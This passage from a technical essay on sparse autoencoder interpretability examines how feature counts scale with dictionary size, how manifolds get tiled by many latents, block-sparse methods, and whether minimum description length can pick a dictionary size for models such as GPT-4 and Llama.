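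- If b is below a, then g is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed value. The dictionary size n therefore grows as D^g, and the number of features found grows only as n^((1+b)/(1+a)). The error on the features already found falls as n^(−b). This is slower than the error from missing features falls, so the total also falls as n^(−b).

If a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the number of features found grows as n^0.73, so a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 29 times as many features. If we take the cutoff at one latent literally, a million latents find about 10,000 features and 100 million find about 300,000. The most common feature takes about 30% of the latents. The model drops constant factors, so the growth rates are more reliable than these counts.

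A single manifold can have a similar effect. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature was a single direction, with a = 0.5. When b was far below a, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Latents keep going to the manifold until the gain from adding another there is no larger than the gain from using it for the most common missing feature. Relative to the manifold's frequency, the gain is D^(−1.5) for the missing feature and b·n₁^(−(1+b)) for the manifold. With b = 0.1 and 100 million latents in total, the two gains are equal when D is about 3.3 million.

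### One curve and very different counts

A measured width exponent gives the smaller of a and b but doesn't identify which. For example, a reducible error that falls as n^(−0.16), close to the GPT-4 value for 32 active latents, could come from any of the layers in the table when the dictionaries are large.

| a | b | Features found when the dictionary grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1 | 1,000 times as many |
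| 0.5 | 0.16 | about 210 times as many |
| 1 | 0.16 | about 55 times as many |

The error falls by two thirds in each case, so a researcher who extrapolated the curve correctly could still be wrong about the number of new features by a factor of almost 20.

Checking which concepts have latents doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In this model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as n^(−(1+min(a, b))). In Claude 3 Sonnet, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of living latents. This implies that the smaller of a and b is close to zero, but it doesn't show which one is smaller.

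Manifolds could also make a definite number of features hard to see in the scaling curve. If b is below a, most of the reducible error comes from features that a large dictionary has already found. Finding the last feature would then hardly change the curve, and further latents could keep lowering the error by tiling the manifolds more finely. The curve for a layer with exactly a million features might have no knee at a million, even if every feature were common enough to learn.

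### Estimating the two exponents

Michaud and colleagues do not claim to know which regime real SAEs are in, because they know neither the true frequencies of features nor the shapes of the manifolds.

To estimate *a*, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they are active. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequency fell with an exponent of 0.74 in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.57 in one of about 32,000. They take this to imply that *a* is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent is one feature. This doesn't fit their formula, in which frequency falls with an exponent of 1 + *a*, so *a* would be −0.26 and −0.43. A negative *a* can't hold for an unlimited list of features, since their frequencies would add up to infinity, but it could describe the more common ones.

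Templeton and colleagues suggested Zipf's law as an explanation for their results, and it would make a close to zero. Any manifold whose loss falls noticeably with added latents would then have b greater than a, and the number of features found would grow as fast as the dictionary. But Zipf's law describes words, and the features of a language model may follow a different distribution. Latent frequencies are also an uncertain guide to that distribution, because tiling and absorption change how often latents are active.

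The exponent b depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres in several dimensions. In dimensions 6 to 8, the loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents and was still falling at 10,000. If common features had this shape, they could take up a very large share of a dictionary.

When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A circle would therefore need about four latents, even if the dictionary had more available. The same happened with JumpReLU SAEs. Varying the distance is probably more realistic, because a feature can be present more or less strongly. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that manifolds don't seriously distort SAE scaling, but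 they remain unsure about manifolds that ripple through many dimensions.

The early plateau is surprising, because shorter arcs reduce the L1 penalty at any distance from the centre. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that extra latents reduce the loss even when the existing ones already span the feature. Suppose two perpendicular latents represent a two-dimensional feature, and the loss is half the squared error plus λ times the total strength of the latents. The penalty makes each strength too small by λ, which leaves an error of λ along both directions. For each unit of its strength, a third latent pointing diagonally between them at first reduces the error term by √2·λ and increases the penalty by only λ.

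This proof assumes that the latents have the best possible strengths for every activation, which an SAE's encoder may not find. The encoder makes a latent active when the activation extends far enough along the latent's encoder direction. On a circle of fixed radius, the latent is therefore active on an arc. If the radius varies, a long activation can pass the threshold even when it points well outside that arc. The plateau may therefore come from the encoder rather than the training objective, in which case better encoders could tile manifolds that standard ones do not.

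TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but they can still have too few active latents to represent a feature accurately. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if a feature fills d dimensions and only k < d active latents are available for it, the number of latents needed to keep the error within a distance ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). For a three-dimensional feature and one active latent, halving ε quadruples this lower bound.

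In their experiment on artificial data, a TopK SAE with 64 active latents used about 32 latents to cover most of a 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension. With 32 active latents, it used about 647, while the number for a four-dimensional feature stayed near eight, still two per dimension. Tiling thus seems to begin with the highest-dimensional features, and having too few active latents makes it much worse.

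### Looking for tiling in trained models

Latents that finely tile a low-dimensional manifold should point in almost the same directions as their neighbours. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Neighbouring latents were more similar than random directions, but few were nearly identical. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined further, with about 262,000 latents, each of these latents had a dead nearest neighbour. Many of the living latents responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues speculate that the SAE began to tile a manifold and then lost one latent from each close pair.

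They also trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on the image classifier Inception v1. More of its latents had a nearly identical neighbour, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

The Gemma result is evidence against very fine tiling, but it does not rule out coarser tiling. If seven latents covered a circle of weekdays, one per day, neighbouring latents would have a similarity of only 0.62. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the directions of latents do not reveal which ones belong to the same manifold. Latents that together span a manifold may even be perpendicular.

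Bhalla and colleagues tested for tiling directly in layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one continuous property, such as temperature, age or colour, and found that the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation from the centre of the Wednesday examples towards the centre of the Thursday examples gradually changed the model's predictions, so the model uses this structure.

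They then trained five types of SAE on the layer, with 8 or 16 latents per dimension and 64 to 256 active on each token. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, whereas a handful of latents would have been enough if the SAE represented the manifold efficiently. Many latents also responded to only part of a manifold, such as one day of the week.

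This is good evidence that SAEs spread manifolds over more latents than necessary. Bhalla and colleagues call the pattern dilution, because the latents overlap instead of dividing the manifold into separate pieces. But not every such latent is redundant. On the manifold of years, some latents responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. If the model uses the digit and the decade separately, these latents could be distinct features. The experiment covered only two dictionary sizes and selected manifolds, so it doesn't establish how many rare features an SAE misses because of tiling.

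Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents from an existing SAE for layer 8 of the language model Mistral 7B, based on their responses to the names of months. The months lie on a ring in the activations. Counting each of the 77 latents as a feature would greatly overstate the number of features for months, though some of the latents may also represent other properties of those words.

### Counting manifolds instead of directions

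A researcher could try to avoid this inflation by counting each manifold once. Several recent methods replace single latents with blocks, small groups of latents that the SAE switches on or off together. A block of two latents can represent every point on a circle, so the circle no longer needs a separate latent for each arc. If every manifold had its own block, additional blocks could lower the error only by finding new features.

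*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows this in Inception v1, where earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE latents for curves of different orientations. A single block responded to curves of all orientations and represented the orientation as a position within the block. Dalili and Mahdavi's version needed 8 blocks for the names of months in Mistral 7B, compared with the 77 latents. In prompts that called for a month, removing one block's component of the activation cut the model's probability for month names from 86% to 41%, so the model uses information in that block.

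Counting blocks instead of individual latents gives a better estimate of the number of features, but one block still doesn't reliably correspond to one manifold. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested a block method on artificial activations built from 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved manifolds. The best-matching block explained 77% of the variance in a feature on average, compared with 36% for the best-matching latent of an ordinary SAE. But some manifolds split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features.

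The random seed affected which manifolds were split across blocks. Each manifold was captured by a single block in at least one of ten runs, so none was impossible to recover. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. The remaining failures matter for counting features in a language model, because no one knows in advance which pairs of blocks to merge.

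A block can also combine several separate features. All the blocks in the main experiments had three dimensions, and some held up to three one-dimensional features. When Jerpelea and Ananthram provided blocks of one, two and three dimensions, none of their training methods sorted the features into blocks of the right size, although a correct assignment would have had a lower loss. Once a feature was assigned to a block early in training, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time.

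The researcher therefore has to choose the dimension of each block as well as the number of blocks. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction in the vision model DINOv3 improved whenever they increased the number of blocks, the number active at once or the dimension of each block, so reconstruction error can't be used to determine the right value for any of them. Blocks with up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average. This suggests a typical size for visual features, but it doesn't show where any particular feature ends.

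Results from a language model also depend on the constraints researchers impose. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Each latent responded to squares and products of the activation's entries. When they limited how many basic directions the latents could combine, five dimensions captured most of the structure of most latents. Without that limit, most latents used nearly all the available dimensions.

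Even a perfectly recovered manifold may not correspond to an obvious number of features. In the block for curves in Inception v1, the largest component completes one cycle as a curve rotates through 360 degrees. The next completes two, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Some of the curve neurons have this symmetry, and Fel and colleagues think these neurons read from the second component. A researcher could count orientation as one feature, or count each component that later parts of the network use separately.

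One of Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks in GPT-2 raises a similar question. It responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each category occupies its own region within the block. The block could be one feature for time or four features that share a few dimensions. One plausible criterion is to separate features that vary independently, such as colour and shape, and keep together those that don't, such as the two coordinates of a point on a circle. This would keep days and months together, because a token that names a day rarely names a month as well. A larger dictionary could still give each category its own block, which would be another case of feature splitting.

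Some methods count a different kind of unit. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a language model's activations as a collection of local regions, each with a few directions of variation. Fel and colleagues point out that such a model assigns each activation to one region instead of adding up several features. For the coloured shapes, the model could need nine regions to cover the combinations of six features.

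Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15–50%, but the overall structure they captured agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Two sets of latents can capture the same structure and divide it into different parts, so agreement on the structure is not enough to count the features. Dooms and colleagues suggest asking which decomposition is easiest to interpret instead of which one is true, though their result doesn't rule out a true decomposition that a better method might find.

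## Whether the shortest description picks out a dictionary size

Extra latents can lower the error whether they represent new features or divide old ones more finely, so researchers can't use the error alone to decide where to stop. They might be able to use description length, because a larger dictionary adds bits to it, while sparser codes or a smaller error remove them.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) suggests that this balance could determine both what a feature is and how many to look for. Features would be the latents in "the simplest factorization of the activations".

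### A bounce in artificial data

To test the idea, Anthropic's researchers created vectors from a known number of features, with only a few active at a time, and randomly projected the vectors into 32 dimensions. They then ran a classical dictionary-learning algorithm with many combinations of dictionary size and L1 penalty.

Each run produced a dictionary and a table of codes, which list how strongly each latent is active on each example. The researchers measured the information in the dictionary and the codes by sorting the entries into a histogram with 100 bins. If a bin holds a share p of all entries, each entry in it takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a table that is mostly zeros takes few bits. The total information is the sum for the dictionary and the codes.

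In a plot of squared error against total information, the solutions "bounced" when the dictionary size matched the true number of features. Dictionaries of that size had the lowest error for a given amount of information and best matched the planted directions. This is probably because a dictionary with too few latents needs denser codes to make up for the missing features, while one with too many takes more information to describe without making the codes much sparser.

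The data was built from discrete features, so the bounce shows only that the measure can recover the number of features when there is one. But before looking for a bounce in real data, the researchers said it would be evidence for "real features", which makes their proposal more testable than most arguments about dictionary size.

### The same measure on a language model

Five months later, Bricken and colleagues reported trying an information measure on their one-layer language model. The model was a favourable case because they expected it to have fewer true features than larger models, so modest dictionaries might cover them all.

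Bricken and colleagues had hoped that the best dictionary would minimise the total information in the autoencoder and the data. However, the total did not generally correspond to how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse the codes were. Some runs with hundreds of active latents and a low error had a lower total than runs with fewer active latents and a higher error. Since the layer has only 512 neurons, a code with hundreds of active latents is hardly sparser than the activations. The researchers relied instead on other signs, including manual inspection, how often latents were active, and the reconstruction error.

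This result is evidence against using total information to judge dictionaries. It is weaker evidence against a bounce, meaning a turn in total information at one dictionary size, because a bounce could exist even if a dense code had the lowest total overall. But if total information can be lowest for dense codes that nobody can interpret, a bounce would also be less convincing as a sign of real features.

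### Choosing a dictionary at a fixed error

Researchers were using description length to choose dictionary sizes before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied it to small patches of images. They add up the bits for the dictionary, the codes and the remaining error, and adjust the number of directions to minimize the total. They treat the probability models behind these bit counts as tools, not as claims about the true nature of the data.

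Ayonrinde and colleagues fix the permitted error in advance and train SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels that stay within it. They round the latents' strengths as coarsely as that error allows, then calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded strengths, which is the average number of bits needed to send each strength. The SAE with the lowest total entropy across its latents is the minimal description length SAE, or MDL-SAE.

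One experiment compared description lengths for dictionaries of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, with a permitted squared error of 0.0150 and about 5 bits for each active latent's strength. Narrow dictionaries used many latents for small fragments of digits and spent most of their bits on the strengths. Wide dictionaries had latents for almost whole digits and needed many bits to identify the active ones. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

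Ayonrinde and colleagues regard this as a bounce in real data. The result shows that description length can select a size for digits, whereas Anthropic found no elbow in the error of its digit classifiers. But Ayonrinde and colleagues trained their SAEs on the images themselves, so the result is not evidence about features inside a network. They also tested only one limit on the error, so it is unclear how the selected size would change with a stricter or looser one.

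For GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared a public SAE with two extremes, using 7 bits per strength. The SAE has 25,000 latents, with an average of 65 active, so describing a token takes at most 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. One extreme is to send all 768 entries of the activation, which takes 5,376 bits. The other is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, for which they reported 13,993 bits. In a reply to a reader, they explained that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits that identify the sequence by the 7 bits for its strength. Their formula adds these numbers, which gives 2,006 bits.

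The SAE still uses the fewest bits, but it explains only 93% of the variance, while Ayonrinde and colleagues count the other two codes as exact. Suppose the missing 7% is spread evenly over the 768 entries and has to be sent with the same precision as the raw activations. This would take roughly 3,900 extra bits, for a total of about 5,300. The SAE would then use only about 1% fewer bits than sending the activations directly, and using the dictionary of whole sequences would take far fewer bits than either. Only the bits needed to write down that enormous dictionary would rule it out. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out, which is reasonable only if the number of tokens is very large compared with the dictionary.

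Another reader asked whether one SAE might be better with few bits and another with more. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected this if all strengths had the same precision, but they had not tested it rigorously. If they are right, the best dictionary size depends on the permitted error.

Fel and colleagues based the permitted error on how much accuracy a task needs. They degraded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 and measured the effect on three tasks. Accuracy at recognising and outlining objects hardly fell until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance, but depth estimation got worse after a loss of only about 10%. This method gives a reason for choosing a particular permitted error, but the choice depends on what the activations are used for.

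They then calculated the description length for their dictionaries of blocks, including the bits for the remaining error and for each token's share of the dictionary. Blocks save bits because the sender identifies a whole block at once. For example, choosing 10 blocks of three latents from 10,000 blocks takes about 111 bits, while choosing any 30 latents from 30,000 takes about 338.

At both error levels, the description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block, and the best block dimension fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. So description length gave a fairly stable estimate of the dimension of a typical visual feature. But the analysis compares block dimensions at several dictionary sizes and doesn't identify any of those sizes as the number of features.

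Selecting a size this way requires training many SAEs. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) instead adds a penalty for each latent to the training objective, alongside the usual L1 penalty. The added penalty equals the latent's largest activation anywhere in the data, so it is zero for a latent that is never active. Training can then remove latents that don't reduce the error enough to offset their penalty, but the number that remain still depends on how the researcher weights the error and the penalties.

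### When the shortest description splits features

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that description length can prevent some unwanted feature splitting. Suppose two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. Another has three latents, one each for A alone, B alone and both together, so at most one is active at a time. The second dictionary has fewer active latents on average.

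The three-latent dictionary does not always give a shorter description, because the sender has to describe the state of three latents instead of two. If A and B are each present on 10% of tokens and occur independently, two latents take 0.938 bits per token and three take 0.954. If B is present on half of the tokens that have A, three latents take only 0.859 bits. The three-latent description becomes the shorter one when B is present on about a quarter of the tokens that have A.

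This rule would prevent many splits between unrelated features. But related features in a language model often occur together much more than a quarter of the time, and the shortest description may then include latents for their combinations. The criterion may therefore give more features than one would get by undoing all the splits.

The coloured shapes from the earlier example show the same problem. The layer has six features, three colours and three shapes, and all nine combinations are equally common. Coding each latent separately takes 5.51 bits with the six-latent dictionary and 4.53 bits with the nine-latent one. With enough data, the bits needed to describe the three extra directions become negligible, so the shortest description uses nine latents.

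A more efficient code would use the fact that there is always exactly one colour and one shape. It needs log₂ 3 bits for each, or 3.17 in total, which is also the number needed to identify one of nine combinations. The smaller dictionary then gives the shorter total description because the dictionary itself takes fewer bits to write down. Changing the code therefore changes the selected number from nine to six, although the layer and the data are the same.

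Ayonrinde and colleagues give a similar example with a general feature, "animal", and a specific one, "bird". A standard SAE may learn one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Sending whether an animal is present and then, only if one is, whether it is a bird takes fewer bits. If animals are present on 10% of tokens and half of them are birds, the description length falls from 0.573 to 0.569 bits per token. Minimizing description length therefore favors keeping the general latent active on every animal, the opposite of feature absorption, but the saving here is very small. Both dictionaries have two latents, so the example concerns what the latents represent, not how many there should be.

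### A worked example for GPT-4

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 can be used to calculate a best dictionary size for a language model. The calculation below is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose a sender transmits the activations for T tokens. Leaving out costs that don't depend on the dictionary size n, each token takes

k·log₂ n + (d/2)·log₂ L(n) + 16·n·d/T bits

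Here k is the number of active latents, d is the number of entries in an activation, and L(n) is the normalised reconstruction error. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active latents. The second is the number needed to send the remaining error, assuming that error is Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. It is negative because it is measured relative to having no reconstruction. The third is each token's share of the bits needed to send the dictionary, at 16 bits per entry.

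The 16 bits are close to what Ramírez and Sapiro's method would use. It gives each dictionary entry (log₂ T)/2 bits, apart from a small correction, because more data justify greater precision. For 40 billion tokens, this is 17.6 bits.

With k = 32 and an assumed d of 4,096, doubling the dictionary adds 32 bits per token to identify the active latents. Doubling from 131,072 latents lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.40, which saves about 170 bits per token, so the larger dictionary clearly gives a shorter description. The saving shrinks as the error approaches its floor, while the number of bits needed to write down the dictionary doubles each time. With 40 billion tokens, the total description is shortest at about 57 million latents.

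The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best dictionary size |
|---|---|
| 32 active latents, 40 billion tokens, 16 bits per entry | 57 million |
| 400 billion tokens | 400 million |
| Unlimited tokens | about 200 billion |
| 8 bits per entry | 100 million |
| 64 active latents | 33 million |
| 128 active latents | 4 million |
| Permitted error of 0.30 | 16 million |
| Permitted error of 0.36 | 0.9 million |
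| Permitted error of 0.42 | 130,000 |

In the last three rows, the receiver accepts the stated error, so the sender sends no bits for the error once the reconstruction is within that limit. The best dictionary is then the smallest one that meets the limit. In the other rows, the sender transmits the error to a fixed, much finer precision.

Every row describes the same layer of GPT-4, yet the best size ranges from 130,000 latents to 200 billion. Most of the changes are reasonable. For example, 8 bits of precision may be more appropriate than 16, because a typical latent in a dictionary of 57 million would be active on only about 22,000 of the 40 billion tokens. By the same rule as before, 22,000 tokens justify about 7 bits per entry.

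Minimizing description length could also determine k, leaving one fewer free choice. With 40 billion tokens and 7 bits for each active latent's strength, the total description length is lowest when k is about 20 and the dictionary has 67 million latents. The result would still depend on the amount of data, the precision and the permitted error.

The minimum is also shallow. Halving or doubling the dictionary of 57 million latents adds only 20 to 30 bits per token to the description, or about 1% of what the dictionary saves. The curve is too flat to show anything like a bounce, and the formula for the error has no special number of latents in it.

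These sizes are also far outside the range of the fit, which covers dictionaries of up to about 100,000 latents. With unlimited tokens, whether a best size exists at all depends on whether the floor is truly constant. If the part of the error that looks constant actually fell with an exponent of 0.02, which would be hard to distinguish from a floor, each doubling would save at least 2,048 × 0.02 = 41 bits and add only 32, so the description would keep getting shorter as the dictionary grew.

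Varying the amount of data could still help test for a definite number of features. If a layer had a finite list of separate features, the best dictionary size should grow with the number of tokens until the dictionary contained all of them, then stop. Latents for frequent combinations could push the final size above the true number, as the coloured shapes show, but the growth should still end. In the GPT-4 calculation, ten times as much data makes the best dictionary seven times larger, with no sign of levelling off, but this follows from the power law, so it isn't separate evidence.

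### Inferring the number from the data

Statisticians have also developed models for inferring the number of latents without comparing separate dictionaries. The best known is Griffiths and Ghahramani's Indian buffet process. It is a prior (an assumption about which codes are likely before seeing the data) that sets no limit on the number of latents.

The name comes from an analogy to a buffet with infinitely many dishes, where each customer is a data point and each dish is a latent. *Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis* (2017) describes the rule for choosing dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, averaging α. The nth customer takes each previously tried dish with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries an average of α/n new dishes. Popular dishes therefore become more popular, and new ones become rarer but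 never stop appearing.

After N customers, the expected number of different dishes is α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), or approximately α(ln N + 0.58). Each customer takes α dishes on average, so α corresponds to k. With α = 32 and 40 billion tokens, the expected number of latents under the prior is about 800, and ten times as many tokens would add only 74.

Researchers combine such a prior with data to infer how many latents are needed. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Approach to Image Super-resolution* (2012) does this for image patches, using a closely related prior. The method returns probabilities for a range of plausible dictionary sizes instead of a single size. According to *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014), an advantage of the Indian buffet process is that the number of latents can grow as more data arrive.

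The inferred number is thus an estimate of how many latents the available data can support. It can keep growing because the prior includes an unlimited supply of rare latents, much as Olah suspects that a language model has a vast number of rare features. The method therefore can't test whether the supply is unlimited. The number of latents expected under the prior also grows only logarithmically, which seems much too slow for language. In Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries kept gaining latents for rarer concepts as they grew to millions of living latents, far more than the 800 expected under the prior. A large dataset can outweigh a prior, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust the default version here.

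Another approach is to calculate a number from a trained dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines the number of "effective features" as e^H, where H is the entropy of how activity is distributed across an SAE's latents. A network with 1,000 interpretable latents might have only 50 effective features if most latents are rarely active. This number is less sensitive than the dictionary size to rare or dead latents, but feature splitting still affects it. If every latent split into two that were each active half as often, e^H would double. The measure estimates how many neurons a layer would need to represent the same activity without interference, not how many properties the layer represents.

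### Descriptions of the network itself

All these methods look for a short description of activations, but interpretability researchers ultimately want to explain how a network computes its outputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies description length to the network's parameters instead. It splits them into C components, of which only a few matter for any one input. Describing an active component takes log₂ C bits to identify it plus a fixed number of bits for its strength, and the formula for an SAE's active latents has the same form. Choosing the number of components therefore involves the same trade-off between a larger set and sparser use. There is no reason to expect the best number of components to equal the best number of latents.

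*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that researchers want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps by which the network transforms an input into an output, and that a short description of the parameters used is only a stand-in for this. A dictionary chosen by compressing activations could have too many latents if some of the distinctions that shorten the description of the activations are irrelevant to the computation. It could also have too few if a rare property barely affects the length of that description but strongly affects the output.

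*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes description length a general standard for comparing explanations of a network, but it acknowledges that standard measures of complexity are a poor model of human readers because they assume unlimited computing capacity. These measures also allow subjective assumptions about which descriptions count as simple, so two researchers who agreed on the data and the permitted error could still select different dictionary sizes.
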